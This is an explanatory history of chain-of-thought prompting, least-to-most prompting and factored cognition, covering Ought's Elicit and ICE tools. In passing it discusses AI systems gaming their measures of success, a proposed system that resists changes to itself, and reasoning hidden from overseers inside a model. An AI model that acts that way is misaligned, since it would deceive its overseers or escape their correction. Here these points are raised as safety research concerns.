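Some users of GPT-3 had known this technique for more than a year by then. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story in response to the player's input, and its paid version ran on GPT-3. According to Gwern, players and early users of OpenAI's own interface found in July 2020 that the model failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them if the user wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them step by step. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted two such experiments that year. In one, GPT-3 checked possible answers one after another.

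Gwern guesses that models don't show their working by default because people rarely do so in the text that models learn from. One exception is a character explaining something to another character, so a game was a reasonable place to discover that models can do it. Gwern also points out that nobody had predicted this ability, and that people found it by playing with the model after its release. If so, the players didn't need a theory of decomposition to find it.

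The journalist Alex Reisner covered the discovery in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, published in *The Atlantic* in April 2026. (4chan is an anonymous message board.) On his website, he summarises the article as arguing that the AI industry is "just copying" the gamers' trick. The gamers certainly preceded the academic papers on GPT-3, but copying is a stronger claim. Wei and colleagues credit no gamers, and by 2022 they could build on their own colleagues' scratchpad work.

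Many people must also have thought independently of the comparison with showing your work at school. Nye's paper takes its title from it, and Andrew Cantino uses it in his blog post *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*. He asked GPT-3 to judge whether various products would sell well to start-ups, and told it to show its work, as you would tell a student.

### What Robertson meant by "amplify"

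The clearest link to safety research among these early discoveries is a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson (2020) used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. Given the title, he may have been trying out a version of iterated amplification.

Robertson almost certainly had Christiano's amplification scheme in mind when he titled the post. The post's two main parts are headed "Factoring" and "Amplification", and he suggests extending the method by prompting GPT-3 to factor questions. He calls the idea unoriginal and claims only the first implementation he knows of. One commenter proposed adding "a sort of distillation step", and distillation is the usual name for the training half of Christiano's scheme, so at least one reader understood the title this way. The evidence is not conclusive, because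 Robertson never mentions Christiano or Ought in the post, and "amplify" is also an ordinary word.

First, Robertson asked GPT-3, in a long conversation, how to sum a list recursively. It made several false starts and at one point proposed halving the list repeatedly, much as merge sort does. Robertson told it that its memory wasn't good enough for this and steered it towards taking one number at a time. He then opened two sessions. In one, GPT-3 removed the first number from the list and returned the rest. In the other, it received the running total and the next number, and returned their sum. Robertson carried the results from one session to the other. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, though he twice had to ask for a new response because the model had not given an answer.

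By the definitions used here, this is factored cognition rather than chain of thought, because the session that does the addition receives neither the list nor the reason for the addition. The early discovery most closely linked to safety research therefore used a different method from the one Google published in 2022.

Robertson's example was also only a demonstration. He reported no success rate, and other users had trouble reproducing his results. Another commenter worried that in examples like this the human does much of the work and supplies it to the model through the context. The concern is fair, since Robertson chose the procedure, corrected the arithmetic and connected the sessions himself, in place of a program.

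### A route from the forum to Google

Robertson's post did reach the academic literature. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited both him and KaryoKleptid with getting GPT-3 to break problems into steps. They noted that a person had guided the model throughout in both cases. They thought one general sentence might be enough, and suggested "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

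They gave much the same reason for it as Nye and colleagues later did, which is that a model has no scratch space if its first token has to contain the verdict. They also warned that a model which commits to an answer too early will spend the rest of its text rationalising it, and cited an essay on rationalisation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Google Brain experiment that placed the reasoning after the answer later supported this.

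Their evidence was thin, however. They measured results only for translation from French, and for reasoning they printed a few sample outputs. The one maths example asked for $f(f(3))$, where $f(x) = x \times x$. GPT-3 split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81.

In 2022 Kojima and colleagues tested a very similar sentence, "Let's think step by step", without any worked examples. It raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, according to the abstract quoted in *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*, a forum post about the paper. Reynolds and McDonell's idea was therefore sound, and testing it on a benchmark would have shown this a year earlier, although the effect might have been smaller on the GPT-3 of early 2021.

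Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, so there is a citation link between the vocabulary of amplification and the chain-of-thought paper. However, they cite the work only for the point that small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Someone on the team had probably seen the passage about splitting problems into steps, and may have remembered it, but nothing in the citation indicates that the passage mattered to the project.

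### MIRI's annotated stories

MIRI reached a related idea through its work on AI safety, also in late 2021. For its Visible Thoughts Project, it wanted long text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon, with the storyteller's thoughts written out before each passage. It offered writers $20,000 for each of the first ten complete stories and $1 million for a set of 100. Each story would have about 1,000 steps of perhaps 300 words each, and most of those words would be thoughts.

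The plan was to train a model on these stories so that it would write out thoughts while producing its own text. People could then watch how it designed a story, and could edit the thoughts to check that the story changed sensibly, which would show that the thoughts had some effect.

A researcher from EleutherAI objected that each story would be about 600 pages long, while the language models of the time could process only about 2,000 tokens at once. MIRI replied that long stories were easier to write per step, but agreed to pay $20 a step for partial ones. The first acceptable submission had 266 steps and earned $5,320.

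One reader asked how MIRI's proposal to train a model on annotated stories related to Ought's work. In Ought's designs, the final answer is built from the answers to subquestions, so a bad one affects the result. A model trained on annotated stories, by contrast, might learn to predict plausible thoughts and plausible stories separately, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it produced the story. MIRI's answer was to test whether editing the thoughts changed the story.

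MIRI's announcement linked to an exploratory study by EleutherAI, probably its experiment on factored cognition with nested arithmetic, so MIRI knew that models could benefit from writing out steps. It still set out to buy a large training set. A few weeks later, the Google Brain paper showed that eight short examples were enough to make a large model write steps before its answers, at least in maths and similar tasks. MIRI's project started too late and moved too slowly to have contributed to that result.

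### The discoveries in order

Gwern calls the later academic work a series of rediscoveries. The known cases differ in what their authors said about where the idea came from:

| Date | Who | What they did | Source they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players and early GPT-3 users | Staged dialogues that worked through a problem | None known |
| 2020 | Robertson | Passed intermediate results between two GPT-3 sessions | An unnamed earlier idea, probably amplification |
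| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | Proposed a general prompt for splitting problems into steps | Robertson and KaryoKleptid |
| 2021 | EleutherAI | Had GPT-3 write out the steps of nested arithmetic | Factored cognition |
| Late 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Had models write out the steps of algorithms | Research on neural networks that run programs |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Put worked steps in ordinary language into prompts | Ling, Cobbe and Nye |

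There is therefore good evidence that the EleutherAI experiment came out of safety research, and Robertson's post probably did too. The papers by Nye and by Wei, which introduced the technique to most researchers, have other documented sources. Users also found the technique within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, before any of the researchers in the table, which is further evidence against a single origin. The idea was easy to stumble on once a capable enough model was available. It is disputed whether it would have mattered if the technique had spread a little earlier or later.

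### From a prompt to a trained habit

A prompt can only bring out steps that a model can already write. In 2021, Nye and colleagues suggested next using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The model would be rewarded for correct answers, with a larger reward for shorter scratchpads, and nobody would have to show it what to write.

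In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write chains of thought, kept the ones that led to correct answers, and trained the model on them. That November, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding the individual steps. According to Gwern, training on written-out reasoning had become standard by 2023 and was producing large gains. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that a model could outperform one 14 times its size if it was allowed to compute for longer on each question.

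The first models sold specifically for their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, came out in 2024. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a bibliography of the subject, lists dozens of papers from 2025 on training models to reason, including the one on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

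In both this training and iterated amplification, a model does better by working through steps and then learns from the result. But a reasoning model typically learns from an outside check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a test that a program must pass, and Christiano's scheme has no such check. Any steps that lead to a correct answer earn the reward, even steps a person would not have chosen.

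The essay *Mind-boggling. Inside an AI* describes research by a group from Google, the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Chicago on how such models reason. On hard problems, the models ask themselves questions, switch approaches and write as if several people with different expertise were arguing. The essay reports that models rewarded only for correct answers develop this style. It resembles the dialogues that AI Dungeon players had to set up by hand. Unlike the workers in Ought's groups, each voice can read everything the others have written.

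The reasoning also does not have to remain in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's new Astra model would use "recurrent depth", in which a model repeats part of its internal computation before it produces the next token. The model can then do the extra work of a chain of thought without writing it out where people can read it.

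## Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting works best when a new problem is about as hard as the examples in the prompt. In May 2022 Zhou and colleagues at Google Brain proposed least-to-most prompting for problems that are harder than the examples. Six of the researchers, including Jason Wei, had also co-written the chain-of-thought paper. In their method, the model first lists easier subproblems and then solves them in order, while a program copies each answer into the next prompt.

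### Joining last letters, call by call

The simplest demonstration extends the last-letter task from the chain-of-thought paper to longer lists of words.

The prompt for the first stage contains one worked example, which splits "think, machine, learning" into "think", then "think, machine", then the whole list. Given a new list, the model writes out growing sublists in the same way, and it made no mistakes on lists of up to 12 words.

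The prompt for the second stage contains two worked examples, which a programmer would call a base case and a recursive step. In the base case, the last letters of "think" and "machine" are "k" and "e", which together make "ke". The recursive step starts from the statement that "think, machine" outputs "ke", then adds the "g" from "learning" to get "keg".

For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the calls to the model go like this:

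| Call | Question | Earlier answers in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the list split? | None | A series of growing sublists |
| 2 | "worm, jackson" | None | m and n make "mn" |
| 3 | "worm, jackson, widow" | "mn" | "mn" and w make "mnw" |
| 4 | "worm, jackson, widow, car" | "mn", "mnw" | "mnw" and r make "mnwr" |

Calls 2 to 4 also start with the two worked examples. By the fourth call, the prompt contains all the working from the earlier calls, though the model needs only "mnw" and the word "car". A worker under factored cognition would get only those two things, as in Robertson's 2020 experiment with GPT-3.

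For comparison, Zhou and colleagues wrote a chain-of-thought prompt with the same two lists, in which the second example works out "keg" from scratch. They tested both prompts on a later GPT-3 model, with 500 lists of each length:

| Words in the list | Answering directly | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
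| 10 | 0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Adding examples to the chain-of-thought prompt did little to close the gap with least-to-most prompting. With eight examples, chain of thought reached 38.4% accuracy on twelve-word lists, though its prompt was more than four times as long as the least-to-most prompt.

Zhou and colleagues print five failed chains of thought that suggest why. In each, the model names every last letter correctly but joins them wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it listed n, e, s and n but wrote "ness" instead of "nesn". Least-to-most prompting asks the model to add only one letter at a time. The model still sometimes makes joining errors, which appeared in 19 of 20 sampled failures on 12-word lists. A 12-word list needs 11 joins, so by Gwern's formula an overall success rate of 74% corresponds to about 97% per join.

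Like chain of thought, the method needs a capable model. An earlier GPT-3 model managed only 0.1% on twelve-word lists, even with four examples.

### Large gains on artificial tasks, small ones on school maths

The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "look thrice after jump", which a system must translate into actions (jump, look, look, look). In its hardest version, the length split, the test action sequences are longer than any in the training data. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of these, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought and 16.7% for direct answers. Some specialised systems had already reached 100%, but they were trained on more than 15,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues used eight examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them.

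But SCAN is a very small language, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of all its commands. The way to split a command also follows directly from the grammar. "Look opposite right thrice" means "look opposite right" three times, so the model only had to learn a few patterns like this one.

On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the gain almost disappeared. With the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples as the only example, least-to-most prompting scored 62.39% and chain of thought 60.87%. The difference came from the longer problems:

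| Steps in the expected solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| 3 | 67.29% | 68.91% |
| 4 | 59.39% | 59.73% |
| 5 or more | 39.07% | 45.23% |

This is roughly what one would expect from a method designed for problems harder than the two-step example. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts, with several examples from GSM8K itself, chain of thought scored 68.61% and least-to-most scored 68.01%.

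An earlier draft reported only 62.77% for that chain-of-thought prompt, because one of its four examples contained a mistake. The question was how much change Sandy gets from $20 after buying drinks for $17, but the worked solution stopped at 17. Correcting it raised the score by almost six points, far more than the overall gain from least-to-most prompting. Small differences between prompting methods on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

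Least-to-most prompting did better than chain-of-thought prompting on numerical questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It scored 73.42% against 59.56% on passages about American football, and 82.45% against 74.77% on other passages. Zhou and colleagues thought this was probably because most DROP problems are trivial to split into subproblems.

### If splitting is the hard part

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the GSM8K problems that their method got wrong and found that the model could solve almost all of them when a person wrote the decomposition. This did not surprise them, because in their experience someone who has broken a maths problem into subproblems they can solve has "essentially solved" it.

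One example problem in the least-to-most prompts is to find Kody's age, given that four years ago he was half as old as Mohamed, who is now 60. The subquestions are how old Mohamed is, how old he was four years ago, and how old Kody was then. Anyone who can write that list already knows how to solve the problem and only has to do the arithmetic.

This matters for factored cognition, which relies on workers to split problems as well as solve the pieces. The GSM8K result suggests that a model can solve the pieces, at least in school maths, and that much of the difficulty lies in the splitting. In factored cognition, the person who splits the problem has only 15 minutes and a narrow view of it. In HCH, that person could ask others how to split the question, but this helps only if they can answer that or split it further. A single question that nobody can answer or split may spoil the final result.

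The finding seems more encouraging for iterated amplification, where a person splits the problem. But the people who wrote these decompositions could have solved the problems themselves, and the fact that they can split a question about Kody's age is little evidence that people can split problems none of them could solve alone.

Examples of how to split a problem also don't transfer well to other kinds of problems. A prompt that teaches a model to split maths problems does not help it with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write a new prompt for that kind of question.

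Splitting questions is not always the main bottleneck, though. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 wrong answers from a similar method on DROP. In 40% of cases, the model had split the question acceptably but got a simple subquestion wrong. In 30%, it had asked the wrong subquestion, and 28% needed a kind of reasoning that the examples did not cover. The model had six billion parameters, far fewer than the largest GPT-3 model, so it is not surprising that it got simple questions wrong more often.

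Some of their questions were hard to split. One passage describes Korean immigrants who left the port of Chemulpo in 1905, took a train to Veracruz, and sailed on from there, and the question is which port they left first. One version of the system asked when they had left each port, got 1905 both times, and wrongly picked Veracruz. The order is obvious from the story, but the split reduced it to two identical dates. Ought's film-review judges had the same trouble when they saw only a few short quotations.

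### A name from the teaching of children with autism

Zhou and colleagues cite *A Comparison of Most-to-Least and Least-to-Most Prompting* (Libby, Weiss and colleagues, 2008) for the name. It is a study of teaching children with autism to build Lego structures, in which "least" and "most" refer to how much the teacher helps. *Least-to-Most Prompting*, part of a University of North Carolina course on teaching toddlers with autism, describes a version in which the child first tries without help. The teacher then gives more and more help, ending with a prompt that ensures success.

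In the language-model method, the problems get harder while the amount of help stays roughly the same. Zhou and colleagues seem to have borrowed the term for its idea of a graded series of prompts, without adapting the teaching procedure itself.

### The citation path to Christiano

Zhou and colleagues cite nothing by Ought or Christiano, but they are indirectly linked to that work through a paper they discuss, *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020) by Perez, Lewis and colleagues, who worked mainly at Facebook and New York University. Perez and colleagues proposed to answer hard questions by "divide-and-conquer", and they cited Christiano's 2018 amplification paper for the idea of using a system's ability to answer simple questions to help answer harder ones. They also thanked Christiano for feedback, and Ethan Perez had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, Ought's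 largest funder. Safety research almost certainly had some influence on their paper.

A typical hard question for Perez and colleagues was "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" The facts are in different places, but a system can easily answer "What profession does H. L. Mencken have?" and "Who was Albert Camus?" Perez and colleagues wanted to split questions this way without the human-labelled examples or hand-written rules that earlier systems had used.

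They first collected about 10 million simple questions, mostly from the web. For each hard question $q$, a program then looked for the two simple questions $s_1$ and $s_2$ that gave the highest value of

$$\hat{v}_q \cdot \hat{v}_{s_1} + \hat{v}_q \cdot \hat{v}_{s_2} - \hat{v}_{s_1} \cdot \hat{v}_{s_2}$$

Each $\hat{v}$ is a list of numbers that represents the words in a question, and the product of two lists is larger when the questions are more similar. The program therefore favoured simple questions that resembled the hard one but not each other. Because the matches were rough, Perez and colleagues used a machine translation technique that learns from two collections of text without labels showing which sentences correspond, instead of training a model to copy the matches. They treated hard questions and pairs of simple ones as if they were two languages.

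A second model answered each simple subquestion separately and returned the sentence containing the answer. A third model received the original question, the paragraphs, the subquestions and the returned sentences, and gave the final answer. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 77.0 to 80.1. On a version with deliberately misleading paragraphs, the score rose from 65.2 to 76.2.

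Most of this gain seems to have come from finding the right sentences. The third model scored 76.9, no better than before, when it got the subquestions without their answers. It scored 80.2 when it got the answers without the subquestions. Even pairs of simple questions chosen at random, with names from the hard question swapped in where possible, raised the score to 78.4. So decomposition helped partly by searching the text, which differs from factored cognition as a theory of reasoning.

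In one respect, Perez and colleagues' method was closer to factored cognition than least-to-most prompting is, because the model that answered a subquestion did not see the original question. Zhou and colleagues mention that method mainly to explain how theirs differs. Theirs involves no training, and its subquestions usually depend on one another, so the model has to solve them in a specific order. Amplification also lets a person choose a subquestion after seeing the previous answer. But Perez and colleagues wrote both subquestions in advance, so this feature probably did not reach Google through their paper.

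The link between Perez and Zhou is therefore the weak one. Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed citing authors and found that fewer than half of references had more than a minor influence. A reference cited as a contrast in a discussion of related work is probably not among the more influential ones. If Perez did influence Zhou, it was most likely through the general idea of answering a hard question by way of easy ones, which was available in many other places.

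### Question answering before 2020

Perez's own reference list includes many of those other places. SHRDLU and LUNAR, question-answering systems from the early 1970s, translated questions into small programs whose parts can be read as subquestions. IBM's Watson, which its developers described in 2010, could split a question in several ways or leave it whole.

In March 2018, two months before Ought presented factored cognition, Talmor and Berant (2018) published *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*. Their system broke a complex question into a sequence of simple ones, answered those with a search engine and a reading-comprehension model, and computed the final answer from the results. Splitting raised the share of questions for which its top answer was correct from 20.8% to 27.5%. (Christiano's HCH is older, from 2016, but there is no sign that Talmor and Berant knew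 of it.)

Sewon Min and colleagues followed with DecompRC, described in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019). It formed subquestions largely from the wording of the original question, which it learned to do from only 400 labelled examples. Perez and colleagues modelled their simple-question answerer on Min's and used one of her test sets. DecompRC was also one of their main comparisons, and its subquestions gave almost the same HotpotQA score as theirs, 79.8. They thank Min and Jonathan Berant for feedback in the same sentence as Christiano. By these measures, their paper owes at least as much to earlier work on question answering as to safety research.

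Solving subquestions in order was not new either. *KBQA* (2019) describes a "divide-and-conquer framework" that would find the birth date of Barack Obama's wife by first asking who she is and then putting her name into the next question. Zhou and colleagues don't cite the paper, so it shows only that others had the same idea.

The team's own earlier work is a more likely source of least-to-most prompting than Christiano's, which is linked to the method only by a chain of two citations. In 2019 Denny Zhou co-wrote a paper on neural networks that learn from small puzzles and then solve larger ones. In 2020 he and Xinyun Chen helped develop a system for SCAN that broke a command into parts, translated them separately and combined the results. Two other members of the least-to-most team, Nathanael Schärli and Nathan Scales, had co-written a paper on measuring how well models handle new combinations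 of familiar parts. Zhou and colleagues cite all three papers and thank Chen for advice. Zhou's slides for a 2023 talk, *Teach LLMs to Reason*, present the method as a way to "enable easy-to-hard generalization by decomposition".

### Successive prompting, decomposed prompting and self-ask

*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) groups least-to-most prompting with three similar methods from late 2022, as ways to split a question and answer one subquestion at a time.

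In Dua and colleagues' successive prompting, the model writes each subquestion only after it has the answer to the previous one. For example, to find who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game, the first subquestion is what field goals were kicked in that half, and the answer is 12, 42 and 33 yards. The second is which of these is the largest, and the third is who kicked the 42-yard field goal. A separate call answers each subquestion from the passage, without the original question, so the answering model is more isolated than in least-to-most prompting. With prompts alone, the best version scored 31.9 on DROP, compared with 27.6 for chain of thought, though a calculator accounted for two points of the difference. A version with a model trained to both write and answer the subquestions scored 51.3.

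Dua and colleagues cite neither the amplification paper nor Ought. They cite a different paper by Ethan Perez, about choosing examples for prompts. They name Text Modular Networks, a 2021 system that learned to split questions for existing question-answering models, as one of the two systems closest to their own.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) goes further towards separate workers. One model writes a kind of program, and each step goes to a handler with its own prompt and examples. A handler can also be ordinary software, such as a search engine, or can split its task again. To reverse a long list, for example, the system splits it in half, reverses each half and joins them in the opposite order. Khot and colleagues compare this to merge sort.

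They also compared the separate handlers with a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same steps, using a harder version of the letter-joining task. The chain-of-thought prompt did worse, and the gap widened on longer inputs. This is some evidence that isolating the steps can itself help, which Ought never managed to show with people. It isn't a clean test, because each handler also had its own examples to learn from.

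There is a citation path to Christiano here, but it is even weaker. Tushar Khot and colleagues cite Perez's decomposition paper once, in a list of eight works on modular systems, and say that they take "particular inspiration" from Text Modular Networks, which Khot had co-written. Christiano appears in their reference list only as a co-author of an OpenAI paper about training models to follow instructions.

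Self-ask, by Ofir Press and colleagues, has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it gives a final answer. Sewon Min, a co-author, had led the work on DecompRC three years earlier. This personal link to the older research on question answering is stronger evidence of influence than a citation of Perez and colleagues would be.

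## Ought's language-model programs and the Elicit research assistant

When Khot and colleagues gave each step of a problem its own prompt in late 2022, Ought already had a product that worked similarly. Elicit is a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. In 2022 it did this through a chain of about ten small tasks, most of which language models performed. Ought still described this work as factored cognition.

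### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought had recorded people thinking in small, explicit steps because it knew of no other concrete way to get examples of reasoning that a machine could imitate. These recordings became less necessary with GPT-3, which could attempt many small tasks from a prompt alone. In December 2020, about half a year after GPT-3 appeared, Ought invited people to test a research assistant built on GPT-3, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Ought*.

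Ought spent much of 2020 on forecasting and wrote a programming library called Ergo for combining people's forecasts with those of statistical models. In a public question session in August 2022, Ought said it had moved on from forecasting because, for many questions, the bottleneck was the research and reasoning behind a good forecast, and better forecasting software did not help with that.

Literature reviews were a convenient place to start. Ought's *Elicit* reported in April 2022 that, before the feature launched, around 30% of the researchers signing up for Elicit said they most needed help with literature reviews. Systematic reviews, which aim to find and combine all the studies on a question, also follow written procedures, which gave Ought steps to copy and benchmarks to compare itself with. Ought also had a safety reason, since it thought that helping a novice reproduce an expert's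 judgement might teach it something about how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Ought was asked in the question session why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. It said part of the reason was that "as a team we just like building things". It also hoped to use Elicit to show that its approach could compete, so that others would adopt it "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

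### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun laid out the theory behind Elicit in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Ought published in April 2022. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together until the final results score well. In a process-based system, people understand how the task divides into steps and supervise the steps directly. Their example of trusting a process is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts.

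Dividing a system into separate parts does not ensure that people can understand what each part does. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go and chess, has a component meant to predict how the game will develop. But training optimises all its components together to win, so the predictive component need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of the game.

The essay gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. First, if AI improves only where outcomes are quickly available, it will get better at persuasion sooner than at policy. Second, a capable system may learn to game its measure of success, which is also the worry behind iterated amplification. A system made of small parts whose roles people understand would have less room to do this.

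All this depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. Ought (2022) calls this "the fundamental problem to solve" and identifies it with factored cognition. Ought's experiments with people had not solved the problem, and the essay contains no new evidence that it can be solved, which Elicit was meant to provide.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that outcome-based training would win anyway. Training a finished system end to end almost always improves its score on any one measure, but makes it less clear what each part does. They suggested that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that made it harder to understand. One commenter on the forum version didn't see why anyone under pressure to get better results would build in such a rule. Another doubted that process-based systems would be easier to understand as they grew.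 Someone who knows what a system was trained to do may be able to predict its failures better than someone reading thousands of lines of code.

The pessimistic forecast has been fairly accurate, since reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from whether their final answers were right. Stuhlmüller and Byun say the essay contains "almost no new ideas" and give most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind.

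### How Elicit answered a question in April 2022

A user typed a question, such as how some supplement affects health. According to the description that Ought (2022) published that month, Elicit then removed words like "the" and "and", and used the remaining keywords to fetch the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search service. A small GPT-3 model ranked the papers, and a second model, trained for the purpose, ranked them again. For each of the top eight, a larger GPT-3 model, which Ought had trained on roughly 2,000 examples, wrote a sentence on what the abstract implied about the question. Other models extracted details such as the number of participants, and a simple word-counting classifier identified the randomised trials.

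Ought's engineers fixed these steps in advance, and no model decided how to split the question, so Elicit was more like a crowdsourcing workflow than like HCH. Ought planned to add automatic splitting later.

Even the small steps were unreliable. When Ought gave GPT-3 an abstract and a few examples, the model sometimes made up findings, although it could have copied a relevant sentence word for word. Training it on more examples made this worse at first. Better examples eventually reduced the rate of misrepresentation to about 10%, which Ought still called unacceptable.

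### One question at three depths

Ought published its tutorial on writing such programs in September 2022. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, call the programs recipes. Their recipe for amplification is a short piece of Python, which in simplified form works like this:

```
answer(question, depth):
    notes = nothing
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = ask the model to split the question
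        notes = answer(each subquestion, depth - 1)
    return the model's answer to the question, given the notes
```

The Primer's example question is how creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. At depth 0, the model answered directly and claimed that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1, the program had the model write subquestions and answer them in parallel, then added the answers to the final prompt. With this background, the model said the evidence was mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction times and others finding no effect. At depth 2, where each subquestion gets its own subquestions, the model called the effect inconclusive.

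With five subquestions each time, the recipe needs 1 call to the model at depth 0, 7 at depth 1 and 37 at depth 2. (Each level takes two calls plus five times the cost of the level below.)

The answers at depths 1 and 2 are more cautious, but it isn't clear that splitting the question was responsible. One of the model's five subquestions was "How does creatine affect cognition?", which repeats the original question. Its answer already included the point that the evidence was mixed, and the final answer at depth 1 closely follows its wording. The model may have benefited mainly from a second attempt. The model also never looked up a study. The Primer presents this as an illustration and doesn't measure whether the answers get better with depth.

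This is still factored cognition in the strict sense, because the prompt tells the model to write subquestions that make sense without the original question, and the calls that answer them are never given the original. One of the Primer's exercises is to include the original question in those calls, which would remove the isolation. The recipe is also close to a small working version of HCH, with a model in place of the person. Despite its name, it leaves out the training half of iterated amplification.

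Another recipe checks an argument one step at a time, as Ought's judges had done with film reviews. In the example, a GSM8K problem, Beth bakes eight dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each gets six. The model gave this answer a 7% probability of being correct, which rose to 32% when it was shown the full solution. When the program asked about each of the four steps separately, assuming the earlier ones were right, the model gave 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%. The product of these is 18%, so checking the steps separately gave the correct solution a lower probability than checking it whole. The Primer leaves readers to work out how anyone could be confident in a long argument, given this result.

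Another recipe has the model choose between searching the web, running a calculation and writing out its reasoning. For a question about the population of Germany, the model gave web search a probability of 99%. Agent frameworks are built around making such choices in a loop. Ought never finished its chapter on repeated choices, but it put code for the chapter online.

### What ICE displays

A recipe can make hundreds of calls, and a wrong final answer gives little indication of which one failed. The Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, records every call. Its browser window has a tree of the calls in the order they ran, a table for comparing many calls of the same kind, and a panel with the exact prompt and output of the selected call. The panel colours the parts of the prompt that the program filled in, to distinguish them from the fixed text.

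ICE can also run the same recipe with a person in place of the model, or with a person who edits the model's suggestions. Ought could therefore have repeated its earlier experiments in ICE by changing one setting.

Ought (2022) said it released ICE and the Primer to help others contribute to process-based supervision. It invited them to write their own recipes because it thought factored cognition research was unusually easy to divide among many people.

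### Iterated decomposition

Ought published its main test of the approach in January 2023. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which a programmer starts with a very simple recipe, runs it on questions with known answers, uses ICE to find the step that failed, and improves that step. Ought applied this cycle to three tasks from Elicit. Two were to identify the placebo used in a medical trial and to describe how well a trial's participants kept to the treatment (adherence). The third was to answer questions from QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions and answers about papers on language processing.

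The starting point was Elicit's existing method. One model picked the most relevant paragraph in the paper, and a GPT-3 model answered from that paragraph alone.

| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's existing method | After iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| The groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Adherence in each group | 135 | 53% | 70% |
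| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of the test sets are very small. The rise from 25% to 65% for placebo descriptions is a rise from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 20. The 135 adherence answers come from fewer than 135 papers, and Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their statistics look somewhat stronger than they are.

Most of the gains came from finding the right text. The existing method misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo, and each time it had picked a paragraph that didn't clearly mention one. This is much the same failure as in the film-review experiment. In 51 cases, the method missed information about adherence that was in the paper, each time because of its choice of paragraph.

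For the placebo question, Reppert and colleagues wrote a recipe in two halves. The first half followed their own reasoning as readers. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could have known which group they were in. The second half checked whether each paragraph showed that there was a placebo, then combined the answers. Using ICE, they found that nearly all the improvement came from the second half. Whenever the first half found a likely placebo group, the answer at its last step was that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it reached no conclusion. A simple rule that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time without a language model, but it could describe the placebo in only 10% of cases.

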